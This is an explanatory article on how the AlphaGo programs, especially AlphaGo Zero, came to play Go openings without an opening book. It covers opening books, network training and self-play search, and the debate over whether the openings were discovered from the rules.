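# How AlphaGo played openings without an opening book, and where its knowledge came from

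## Go openings, opening books and the versions of AlphaGo

AlphaGo is a family of programs that play the board game Go, developed by DeepMind, Google's British artificial intelligence company. Between 2015 and 2017, they won almost every formal game against professional players. The early versions learned from records of games between people. The last one, AlphaGo Zero, received the rules of Go but no human games. Within three days of playing against itself, it produced corner openings that professionals use. According to David Silver, the lead researcher, it then dropped them for variants that people did not know or play (Le Roux, 2017, *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter*).

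Some people think AlphaGo Zero discovered its openings from the rules, while others think its designers had built in much of the knowledge. A more sceptical view is that we can learn little about a program's knowledge from whether its moves match a professional's.

### How a game of Go begins

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player who completely surrounds enemy stones removes them, and the player who occupies or surrounds more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's chief executive wrote in *AlphaGo*, the post presenting the program, that the game originated in China more than 2,500 years ago and had more than 40 million players (Hassabis, 2016).

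The board starts empty, with 361 points to choose from. The corners are the easiest places to make territory because two edges of the board already form part of the boundary, so a player needs fewer stones to enclose the same area. Players usually claim the corners first, then the sides, and then the centre.

*Active Opening Book Application for Monte-Carlo Tree Search in 19×19 Go* (Baier and Winands, 2011) defines two Japanese terms for this phase. *Fuseki* is the whole-board opening, in which players spread their moves thinly to stake out corners and sides before serious fighting starts. A *joseki* is an established sequence of moves in one area, typically a corner, that players consider locally best and fair to both sides. Most of Go's opening theory, the accumulated study of early moves, concerns joseki.

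A typical joseki starts when one player holds a corner with a single stone and the other plays close by. Some moves later, one side may have secure points along the edge and the other a line of stones facing the centre. That exchange is fair only locally, because the line of stones is worth much less if the opponent already has a strong position in front of it. A player therefore has to pick the joseki that suits the rest of the board. Baier and Winands cite a proverb that learning joseki makes a player two stones weaker and studying them makes a player four stones stronger, meaning that memorising the sequences does harm until the player understands what they are for.

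Players developed this theory through play rather than deriving it from the rules. They try a move, opponents look for an answer, and the moves that hold up enter the common repertoire, which teachers and textbooks pass on. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues that introduced AlphaGo Zero, describes human Go knowledge as the product of millions of games over thousands of years, distilled into patterns, proverbs and books. According to one saying, the fourth line from the edge of the board gives influence, the third gives territory and the second gives only defeat.

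Such advice is open to revision. DeepMind (2017) quoted the saying in an April post about a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line and came out ahead. The post also listed the early 3-3 invasion among AlphaGo's opening novelties. In this move, a player places a stone on the third line from both edges, inside a corner the opponent already holds. Conventional theory advised against playing it so early.

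### Opening books

An opening book, despite the name, is not a text about openings. It is a table stored in a program, which pairs early positions with the moves to play in them. A toy book for Go could have three lines, with letters for the columns of the board and numbers for the rows:

| Position on the board | Move to play |
|---|---|
| Empty | Black at Q16, in the upper right corner |
| Black at Q16 | White at D4, in the lower left corner |
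| Black at Q16, White at D4 | Black at Q4, in the lower right corner |

Before each move, the program looks for the current position in the left-hand column. If it finds the position, it plays the move beside it without calculating anything. If White answers Q16 with D16 instead of D4, the table has no matching line, so the program must calculate its move.

A Go game soon reaches positions that an opening book doesn't contain. Each corner allows many joseki, and the combinations multiply. Even with only 20 sequences per corner, the four corners allow 160,000 arrangements. *Computer Go and Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a 2016 dissertation, proposes comparing the board with clusters of similar expert positions, because a book that needs an exact match stops being useful sooner.

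Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had two kinds of opening book. Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, compiled the first by hand. It covered about 4,000 positions, and when a game reached one of them, Deep Blue immediately played the book's move. IBM's engineers built the second, called the extended book, from statistics on 700,000 grandmaster games. A move received a bonus, worth up to half a pawn, if strong players had chosen it often, recently and with good results. Usually the bonus only made Deep Blue's own calculation favour the move more, but a large enough bonus could determine the choice by itself.

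In 1996 a configuration error left Deep Blue without its handmade book for a whole game against Kasparov. It still followed opening theory as far as move 13, because the extended book biased its calculation toward those moves. A program can therefore play human openings without looking them up in the ordinary sense, if human games have shaped its preferences.

Baier and Winands tried both methods in Go. They gave the program Orego a book built from about 50,000 records of games by strong players. One part stored whole-board positions from the first 50 moves, and the other stored each corner separately up to move 100, so a familiar corner would match regardless of the rest of the board. Orego won 40.2 percent of its games against an older program, GNU Go, when it played the most frequent stored move, and 39.3 percent without any book, a difference that could be due to chance. Baier and Winands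 suspect that Orego gained from correct local replies but lost that gain because it had no overall strategy.

Orego did better, winning 44.2 percent of its games, when the book only gave its moves a head start. Each stored move began the calculation with 40 imaginary wins, and the program could still reject it. Many Faces of Go, another program of the period, used its book in a similar way. Baier (2011), on the Computer-go mailing list, quotes a description of that book as a bias on the search and never a way to choose a move quickly. With the head start, Orego won 50.6 percent of its games against a copy of itself without a book. This was not a significant gain, probably because the copy's odd early moves took the game out of the book almost immediately.

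Baier and Winands deliberately chose to use human games. Earlier work on the small 9×9 board had produced opening books from programs' own games, but these books seemed to them to contain less general Go knowledge and more of the particular program's quirks. They expected human games to remain the better source at least until computers surpassed people at Go and could refine opening theory themselves.

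### The parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo relies on neural networks. A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers in small steps to bring the output closer to a target.

A **policy network** takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. In the first AlphaGo, the network learned to predict the move a human player had chosen in the same position. Its probabilities serve as the *prior*, an initial estimate of which moves are worth examining when the program looks ahead. If human players nearly always continue a joseki in one way, the network gives that continuation a high probability without looking it up in a table. It also gives probabilities for positions that never arose in any human game, which an opening book would not cover.

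A **value network** takes a position and returns a single number that estimates who will win. It is trained to predict the winner of the game each position came from. The estimate matters most in the opening, where the consequences of a move may appear only a hundred moves later and a program cannot calculate every possibility that far ahead.

**Tree search** (in full, Monte Carlo tree search) looks ahead from the current position. The program follows one line of moves after another, starting with moves that have a high prior. It estimates the position at the end of each line and averages the estimates back over the moves that led there. It spends more of the remaining search on moves with good averages, and in a match it plays the move it has examined most often. This move can differ from the one the policy network rated highest, but the program may barely examine a move that starts with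 a very low prior.

**Self-play** is training in which a program learns only from games it plays against itself. In its October announcement of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind (2017) described a cycle in which the network learns to predict the moves and winners of its own games and then plays new games at a higher level. A network can start such a cycle with random numbers or with an existing ability to imitate people, and this difference is crucial to where its openings come from.

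### What the 2016 program took from human players

Go programs of the period commonly had opening books. *Meta Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Automatic Opening Book Generation* (2009) assumes that tree-search programs need one to perform better. The first AlphaGo did not use one. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the 2016 paper in which Silver, Huang and colleagues presented the program, includes an opening book in a short list of techniques that AlphaGo does not use. It cites Baier and Winands's paper on Orego for the technique.

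AlphaGo still learned human openings through its training. Its policy network trained on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, a site for playing Go online. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, which on that server means strong amateurs. After about three weeks of training, the best network predicted the human move in 57 percent of positions it had not trained on, compared with 44.4 percent for the previous best from other research groups. Most of the game records in Orego's book came from the same server, but DeepMind turned this kind of material into move probabilities instead of a table.

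Next, a copy of the human-trained network played against earlier versions of itself for a day, and training made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. The resulting network beat the human-trained network in more than 80 percent of their games.

The value network was trained last. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so a value network trained on the KGS games memorised their results and did poorly on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million more games, without human players, and took one position from each. In each game, the human-trained network picked the moves up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random move, and the stronger self-play network finished the game. The openings in these games thus came from a network that imitated people.

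During matches, AlphaGo's search took its priors from the human-trained network, because AlphaGo played better that way than with priors from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans pick a diverse set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on the single best move, which would leave the search with fewer alternatives to compare. They qualify this explanation with "presumably" and report no separate test of it. AlphaGo still used the self-play network's games as the basis for its value network, which judged positions better than one based on the human-trained network's games. But in any opening, AlphaGo first examined the moves that strong amateurs would probably have played.

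AlphaGo also drew on human games to evaluate positions. Half of each evaluation came from the value network and half from playing the game out at high speed. The fast model that chose moves in these playouts had learned from 8 million positions in human games on another server, Tygem.

### Four versions and what each received

AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are named after the players they beat, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero came later. The table compares what went into each of the four versions. "Handmade features" are facts about a position that people chose and programmed the computer to work out in advance, such as how many stones a move would capture.

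| Version | Known for | Human games | Handmade features | Rules of Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | Yes, about 30 million positions for the policy network | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, March 2016 | Yes, by a similar method | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes, directly or through earlier versions | Yes, the same as Lee | Yes |
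| AlphaGo Zero | Beat Lee 100–0 and Master 89–11, published October 2017 | None | None; it received the stones, recent positions and the colour to play | Yes |

The explicit statement that AlphaGo used no opening book is about AlphaGo Fan. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero uses, mainly the rules, a scoring method and the shape and symmetries of the board, and say it uses nothing else, which excludes a book. They make no equally direct statement about Lee or Master. They describe Lee as similar to Fan in most regards and do not mention a book among the differences. They say Master used the same search algorithm as Zero.

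Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* likewise describes a system that uses no "database" of moves. The same article also describes AlphaGo as consulting the entire online library of Go, but its editors have marked that passage as needing a citation, and neither of DeepMind's papers supports the claim.

### The disputed training of AlphaGo Master

In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in Wuzhen, China. Silver gave a talk there about the program the day after the first game. Okun, reporting from the event, wrote that this version, Master, had trained entirely on self-play games of its predecessors. Silver said AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best data available.

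The AlphaGo Zero paper gives a different account, in which Master's training "was initialised by supervised learning from human data", meaning that it began by imitating human moves. This fits what Silver said when the paper came out in October. Le Roux quotes him as saying that "all previous versions" had been told what human experts played in particular positions.

The paper is better evidence than Okun's summary of a talk, because the developers wrote it and it specifies the starting point. Silver, answering questions on Reddit as David_Silver, said the team submitted it on 7 April, several weeks before Wuzhen, so it is not simply a later correction. The team may have revised the text after submitting it, though.

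Both accounts could also be true, though the two sources don't contain enough to tell. Master may have started from a network that imitated people and then trained only on games between programs, and a speaker describing what was new would naturally focus on the later training. Or DeepMind may have retrained the program between the online games in January, which the paper uses to identify Master, and the match in May.

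Human knowledge would have reached Master in any of these cases. Suppose that strong amateurs usually answer a certain corner move in one way. AlphaGo Fan's policy network learns to give that answer a high probability, so the search examines it early and often plays it in AlphaGo's own games. A successor that trains on the records of those games learns the same answer without processing any human games. Further training will remove the habit if it loses games, but will do little to remove it if the alternatives are about equally good.

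Near-ties of this kind are common in openings, and they make Master's style hard to interpret. In *Exploring the Frontiers of Knowledge (Demis Hassabis)*, forum notes on a talk in Cambridge in March 2017, Uberdude reports asking Hassabis why Master opened less conventionally than its predecessor. Hassabis reportedly answered that the team had changed a setting, so that the program might choose the fifth-best move if it was only a little worse. If the notes are accurate, some of Master's originality came from choosing more freely among nearly equal moves, so its unusual openings are poor evidence that it had moved away from its human starting point.

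AlphaGo Zero had no such starting point. Its network began with random weights, its first games consisted of random moves, and it trained only on games it played against itself. Any professional joseki that appears in those games must have come from the rules, the training method or the designers' choices, and not from human game records, even indirectly.

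## How self-play produced opening moves in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by repeating a cycle of playing games against itself, training on them, and playing new games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that each cycle made the program slightly stronger. No step in the cycle was specific to openings. The program chose its first move in the same way as its hundredth, apart from some extra randomness in the early moves.

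### Playing a game with random weights

Earlier versions of AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. Silver and colleagues combined them into one network with two outputs. For a position *s*, the network gives move probabilities *p* for each of the 361 points and for passing. It also gives a value *v* between −1 (the player to move is certain to lose) and +1 (certain to win). A value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60 percent chance of winning. The network's weights θ, its adjustable numbers, were random at the start, so neither output contained any information about Go.

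The program could still play complete games in this state. Before each move it ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed one line of moves until it reached a position the search had not yet examined. The network evaluated that position once. The network's move probabilities became the priors for the moves available there, and its value went into the running average of every move along the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

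AlphaGo Zero did not use the fast playouts of the earlier versions. It evaluated positions only by the network's value, unless a simulation reached the end of the game.

After the last simulation, the program counted how many times it had tried, or visited, each move. A move with 400 of the 1,600 visits had a visit share of 0.25. The program used the list of these shares, written π, to choose its move and stored it as a training target for the network.

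A game ended when both players passed, when one resigned or after 722 moves. The program then worked out the winner from the scoring rules and labelled every position in the game with a result *z*, which was +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise. For each position, the program stored the stones on the board, the visit shares from the search and *z*.

### How the search divides its attention

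At each step of a simulation, the search takes the move *a* with the highest total of

Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) = k · P(a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(a)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move *a*, as seen by the player choosing the move.
- P(a) is the prior of the move.
- N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves in that position.
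- k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Silver and colleagues call it c_puct.

U is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or few visits. A move's bonus shrinks when the search visits that move and grows slowly when it visits others, so the priors matter most early in a search.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can overturn the network's first choice. Suppose there are three candidate moves in a corner, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that k is 1. After 100 simulations, the search might look like this:

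| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 59 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10 / 60 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 22 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 10 / 23 = 0.13 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.1 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.1 × 10 / 20 = 0.05 | 0.25 |

The 10 in the bonus column is the square root of the 100 visits so far. Move C has the smallest bonus but the best average, so the next simulation goes to C. If the averages stay the same for the rest of the search, A will finish with about 232 visits (a share of 0.145), B with 77 (0.048) and C with 1,291 (0.807). All three totals will then be about 0.203. The target for C is therefore about 0.81, up from the probability of 0.1 that the network had given it.

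The search can make this correction because it applies the network to later positions. The network may underrate C in the current position but, three or four moves later, correctly rate the position as good for the player who chose C. Silver and colleagues measured how much this lookahead adds in the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which they trained for 40 days. They used Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games. The network was rated 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, when it played its top move without any search, and 5,185 with search.

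### Training the network on its own games

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the error in predicting the winner. If the network gave a position a value of 0.10 and the player to move won, the error is (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81. If that player lost, it is 1.21.

The term −πᵀ log p measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the visit shares. It is the sum of each move's visit share times the logarithm of its probability, with the sign reversed. In the example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.99. If training shifts them to 0.55, 0.29 and 0.16, the term falls to 1.62. It would reach its minimum, 0.60, if the probabilities equalled the visit shares.

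The last term, c‖θ‖², adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by a constant, 0.0001. This discourages large weights and makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

The winner of the game appears only in the first term of the loss function, so the network learns to imitate the search's choice in a position even if the player who made that choice lost. Results affect the move probabilities indirectly, by changing the value estimates that guide later searches, from which the network then learns.

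Over three days, DeepMind trained the network on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the current network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent of them, a margin meant to keep a network from being promoted by luck. The best network then generated the next 25,000 games. If training had made an opening move more likely, the search in those games would start with a higher prior probability for that move and reach its good continuations sooner, leaving more simulations for the moves after that.

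Satinder Singh, who wrote a commentary on the work for *Nature*, says in Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input* that using search during training made AlphaGo Zero both faster to train and stronger in the end. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Lee's value network had already learned from fast games played by the full program, so the article overstates the contrast when it says that AlphaGo Lee looked ahead in matches but not in practice games. Silver and colleagues called this earlier training "an initial step" towards the method of AlphaGo Zero, in which the search also supplied the targets for the move probabilities.

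### How the end of a game shapes its beginning

A search of 1,600 simulations from an empty board covers very little, because there are about 130,000 ways to play the first two moves alone. The program therefore depended on the network's value estimates to judge its openings, and those estimates were random at the start of training.

A game's final result is a crude label for its opening positions. Black may play a corner perfectly and lose the game through a blunder 150 moves later, and the corner position is still labeled a loss. Over many games, such accidents tend to cancel out. The average result is the prediction with the smallest squared error, so if Black wins 550 of 1,000 games that pass through a position, the best value for Black is (550 − 450) / 1,000, or 0.10. With 1,000 games, chance alone typically moves this average by about 0.03. Reliably distinguishing an opening worth 0.10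 from one worth 0.05 takes several thousand games. Those games don't all have to reach the same full board, because the network gives similar values to similar positions. DeepMind also rotated and reflected the training positions, so the network could apply what it learned in one corner to the other three.

AlphaGo Zero's play probably improved first near the end of the game and last in the opening. In random games, the winner is easy to predict only near the end, when one player's stones control most of the board. Once the network evaluates those positions correctly, the search can choose moves that lead to the good ones from a few moves earlier. Play from there on becomes less random, which makes the winner predictable a little earlier too. Silver and colleagues did not measure this order, but it fits the mechanism and the sample games they published.

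The value of an opening also depends on how the program currently plays, because the network estimates which side will win if both continue to play that way. This estimate can differ a lot from the result of perfect play. A poor corner move may score well for hours because the program hasn't yet learned to punish it. Once the program does, the move starts to lose and its value drops. The old results leave the training data fairly quickly, since training used only the most recent 500,000 games, or about seven hours of play at the run's average pace.

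Silver and colleagues describe the method as a form of policy iteration, an older family of algorithms that alternate between evaluating the current way of playing and improving it. This process naturally produces joseki. If one side's reply in a corner gives up too much, the search will find a way to exploit it, the network will learn to predict the exploit, and the other side's search will look for a better reply. The sequence remains common only while neither side's search finds a better move.

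### Why the program did not repeat one opening

A program that always played the move its search had visited most would tend to repeat the same opening and learn little about the alternatives. AlphaGo Zero had two sources of variety.

For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, 15 for each side, the program chose each move at random, with probability equal to its visit share. In the invented example, it would play C about 81 percent of the time, A 14 or 15 percent and B 5 percent. If the top move had a visit share of 80 percent at every turn, only about one game in 800 would follow the top choices through all 30 moves. After move 30, the program always played the most visited move.

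The program also added noise to the priors at the start of each search, throughout the game. Three quarters of the adjusted prior came from the network and one quarter from random numbers. The program drew these numbers from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random probabilities that add up to 1. DeepMind chose a setting that concentrates most of the total on a few moves. If a move has a prior of 0.001 and a noise value of 0.2, its adjusted prior is 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.051, which is about 50 times the original.

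When noise raises a move's prior, the search will probably look at that move. If the replies are bad, the move's average value stays low and the remaining visits go to other moves. If the move turns out well, it collects visits, the network learns a higher prior for it, and later searches examine it without the noise. In this way, a corner variation that appeared in no earlier game can replace an established one.

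### What appeared in the three-day run

The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, an average of about 68,000 an hour. Silver and colleagues tracked corner sequences through these games and published sample games from different stages. Their main observations give the following timeline:

| Hours of training | Observation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Random moves |
| 3 | A sample game consists largely of attempts to capture stones |
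| 10 | The most common corner sequence contains a weak move |
| 19 | A sample game shows the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive |
| 36 | The program is stronger than AlphaGo Lee |
| 47 | The 3-3 invasion is the most common corner sequence |
| After 47 | A new variation overtakes it |
| 70 | A sample game has several simultaneous battles and ends in a half-point win |
| 72 | The program beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match |

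"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" reports when each of five selected joseki from human professional play first occurred in self-play. Rotated and mirrored versions count as the same sequence. All five, which are between 6 and 12 moves long, occurred within the three days of training. The paper labels them "pincer 3-3 point", "knight's move pincer", "small avalanche", "5-3 point press" and "attach and draw back". A pincer traps an approaching stone between the corner stone and a new one. In "attach and draw back", a player places a stone directly against an enemy stone and, after the reply, pulls back to a solid connection.

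Silver and colleagues call these joseki "discovered" at their first occurrence, which means only that the sequence appeared on the board once. With random sampling in the opening and millions of games, a short sequence can appear before the program regularly plays it.

A separate timeline shows five corner sequences, each of which the program played more often than any other during at least one round of training. The weak choice at 10 hours was probably the one DeepMind's plots label "1-1 point". That point is the very corner of the board, where a stone surrounds almost nothing and has only two neighbouring points. The paper doesn't explain why the program favoured a weak move at this stage, but a likely reason is that neither side could yet exploit the wasted turn.

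By 47 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero favoured the 3-3 invasion. It had already been stronger than AlphaGo Lee for 11 hours, so the preference was not a result of weak play. Silver and colleagues remark that the joseki is also common among human professionals, which is true of the sequence but misleading about its timing. Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, an article for the European Go Federation, that people would once have ridiculed an invasion under a lone corner stone on the 4-4 point. The usual sequence gives the defender a strong wall facing the centre, which players considered worth far more than the invader's small corner. They invaded when other approaches to the corner were unattractive. Lin says professionals took up and refined the early invasion after AlphaGo Master's online games in January 2017.

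The new variation that AlphaGo Zero later preferred is probably the sequence labelled "3-3 point knight's move" in the paper's plots. A knight's move in Go has the same shape as in chess, two points in one direction and one to the side.

A similar replacement took place in Leela Zero, an open-source program that volunteers trained by the same method. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (2018) extracted corner patterns from up to 1,000 games from each of about 110 successive versions. Another 361points article, *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, follows two ways of continuing after a 3-3 invasion. The simpler one, a *hane*, bends around the opponent's stone. It appeared about a third of the way through the record, peaked at around two thirds and then declined. The program discovered a knight's move later, and this replaced the *hane*,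 becoming popular around the three-quarter mark. The *hane* was easier to find, and it remained in use until the games contained enough examples of a better move.

### How rare the joseki were

Silver and colleagues also plotted how often each sequence occurred as training progressed. All five human joseki were rare. The vertical axes of the plots end at values between 0.000025 and 0.004. The captions label the quantity "frequency" but don't specify what it is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of games, the rarest joseki never appeared in more than about one game in 40,000, and the most common in no more than one in 250. If it is a fraction of corners, the rates per game would still be low, though they could be up to four times higher because each game has four corners.

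Even the program's favourite sequences were uncommon. DeepMind plotted the five favourites and one additional variation, and the frequency axes of the six plots end between 0.00045 and 0.035. Three end at 0.0006 or lower. At most one of those three can show the additional variation, so at least two sequences became favourites with a frequency of no more than 6 in 10,000. A sequence could therefore be the most frequently played, ahead of a very large number of alternatives, without appearing in many games.

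These joseki could have low frequencies even if the program rated them highly, because an exact sequence is rare whenever each of its moves has reasonable alternatives. If the program chose the joseki move half the time at each of 12 steps, the whole sequence would appear about once in 4,096 attempts, a frequency of about 0.00024, which is within the range of the plots. A game may also go uncounted if a player changes the order of two moves or leaves the corner for a more urgent point elsewhere. The frequencies alone are not enough to tell whether the program rated a joseki highly but often varied it, or reached it mainly by accident.

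Match games suggest that AlphaGo Zero played some openings consistently. In a forum thread on the program's release, *AlphaGo Zero*, Uberdude (2017) examined 20 published games between the 40-day version and AlphaGo Master. One new corner sequence appeared in eight of them, beginning after one side had approached a stone on the 4-4 point from both directions. Uberdude found no example of it in a database of professional games. AlphaGo Zero took the same side of the sequence each time and won seven of the eight games.

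A rate of 8 in 20 is far above anything in the self-play plots. The rates are not directly comparable, since the match involved a larger network, a different opponent and two hours of thinking time per player. But part of the gap probably arises because self-play deliberately varied the first 30 moves, while a program playing for strength keeps returning to its top choice. The self-play plots therefore probably understate how often AlphaGo Zero would have played its preferred joseki in serious games.

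Exact sequences are also only a small part of opening play. On the same forum, sorin (2017) noted in *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* that both the three-day and the 40-day versions ended up placing most of their early stones on the third and fourth lines, as people do. This was an informal reading of the published games, but a count of particular joseki would not show this habit.

### Games at 3, 19 and 70 hours

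Silver and colleagues printed the first 80 moves of three fast self-play games to show how the style changed. In the game played after 3 hours of training, both sides chase captures greedily, as human beginners do. Capturing is probably among the easiest things to learn from results, because it removes enemy stones at once and often decides games between weak players. A stone near one corner can also help in a fight on the other side of the board, but that benefit is much less directly connected with winning.

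The self-play game from 19 hours into training shows what Silver and colleagues call the fundamentals of life-and-death, influence and territory. Life-and-death concerns whether a surrounded group can avoid capture. Influence is the power of stones over an area that neither player has yet enclosed. A program cannot soundly judge a joseki that trades territory for influence unless it can estimate the value of that influence.

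At 70 hours of training, the players fought several battles at once, including a complicated *ko*. In a ko, the two sides could recapture a single stone forever, so the rules require a player to move elsewhere before taking it back. The outcome therefore depends on threats all over the board. White won by half a point, the smallest margin possible when White receives 7.5 points for moving second.

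The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* compares this sequence to a human student's progress, describing a program that soon gave up naive short-term goals and went on to produce many of the patterns of top players. The resemblance is only rough, because AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders much later in its training, while people learn them among their first lessons. Three games that the developers chose as illustrations are also weak evidence for distinct stages. Silver and colleagues released a fuller series, with longer games from regular intervals of the run, so other players could check the progression.

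## The case that the openings were discovered from the rules

AlphaGo Zero's developers think it found its openings by itself. Silver and colleagues write that it came to understand the whole-board opening, influence, territory and other Go concepts, "all discovered from first principles". When they announced the program, Silver and Hassabis wrote that it had accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days and was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

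Their reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. No human games went in. The network began with random weights and trained only on games it had played against itself.
2. Human openings came out. At least five joseki from professional play occurred in those games within three days.
3. Human games are therefore not necessary for producing human openings.

One program that learned openings without human games is enough to show that such games aren't necessary. Anyone who disagrees has to show that human games influenced the program. DeepMind compared the network with professional games only to test how well it predicted their moves and winners. It used an automatic procedure to tune the search settings for strength in self-play, not resemblance to human play.

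The claim that AlphaGo Zero discovered the openings *from the rules* is stronger, because it also assumes that nothing else the designers supplied steered the program towards them. Critics dispute that assumption. Defenders can reply that the network, the search and the training procedure are general tools, and that none of them contains a corner sequence.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that expert data from human games may "impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it, since an imitator picks up people's mistakes along with their skill. Establishing this takes a comparison between programs that differ in their use of human games, not a single example.

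### A network trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is poor evidence of the effect of the training games, because the two programs also had different network designs. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added around 600 Elo points, even with the same training games. To isolate the effect of the games, they trained a second network with the same architecture as the three-day AlphaGo Zero on amateur games from the KGS server.

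They then tested the networks on a collection of professional games. The size of a network is given in blocks, which are groups of layers.

| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days on KGS games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

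The human-trained network was the best at predicting professional moves. With tree search added, it also played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues say this suggests that self-play may lead to a strategy "qualitatively different" from human play.

For people who think the openings were discovered from the rules, AlphaGo Zero's agreement with professionals matters as much as its differences from them. For most of a game, a player has well over a hundred legal moves, so a random guess would match the professional's move less than 1 percent of the time. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network matched it 49 percent of the time without learning from any human games. Professionals often choose different moves in the same position, so a perfect match isn't realistic, and even the network trained on human games matched only 54.3 percent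 of the time. People who hold the discovery view think the program and the professionals agreed this often because they were trying to win the same game, and the same moves helped both.

But these percentages cover whole games, and Silver and colleagues don't give a separate figure for openings. Many moves in Go answer a direct threat, such as an attempt to capture a large group, and any competent player would find them. Agreement in the opening could be well below 50 percent or above it.

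The last column of the table contradicts the text of the same paper. Lower numbers are better, and a network that rated every game as even would score 0.25. By these figures, AlphaGo Zero predicted the winners of professional games better than the human-trained network did, but according to the text it predicted them worse. If the table is right, self-play trained the network to judge positions from human games better than training on human games did, which would be notable support for the discovery view. Because of the contradiction, neither version is safe to rely on.

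The comparison also favours self-play because the three-day run produced about 30 times as many games as the KGS collection that the first AlphaGo learned from. AlphaGo Zero's advantage may come partly from having more games and partly from having games between stronger players. This distinction matters for the claim that human play sets a ceiling, but it hardly matters for building a Go program, because a program can always play more games against itself, while the supply of human games is limited.

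### AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master

The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, with two hours of thinking time for each player. Master used the same learning algorithm and kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started by imitating human games and then went on to self-play. Human games might be expected to help most in a program trained this way, whereas the human-trained network only imitated people.

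The score was in line with a separate tournament, played at five seconds per move, in which Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero 327 Elo points above Master. That gap predicts about 87 wins in 100 games.

The match shows that a program can learn without human games and become stronger than one that started from them, but it doesn't show that starting from human games held Master back. Master also used handmade features and fast playouts, which AlphaGo Zero did not, and any of these differences could have contributed to its losses. A cleaner experiment would have compared two otherwise identical programs, one trained from random weights and one from the human-trained network, but the paper reports no such comparison.

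### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computing power are the most effective in the end. He sees the history of Go programs as part of a wider pattern. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and eventually someone else succeeds with search and learning on a much larger scale.

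Sutton writes that Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game, and that this effort proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. Self-play was also important, because it let programs use computing power to learn to judge positions better. A self-play program can improve its openings given only more computing time, whereas an opening book improves only when someone adds better games or moves.

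Sutton's argument is about which research strategy succeeds, and it doesn't settle where a particular opening came from. A program could beat all its rivals through self-play and still get its openings from something in its design. His essay also simplifies the history. Michael Nielsen agrees that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, supports Sutton's thesis, but he points out that Deep Blue, Sutton's example from chess, succeeded through expert knowledge as well as massive search.

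Sutton's later statements are milder. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that the success of AlphaGo and AlphaZero made him feel "vindicated", but also that "it could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help. He sees no reason in principle why built-in knowledge and learning should conflict, but he thinks that in practice people attached to human knowledge end up neglecting learning.

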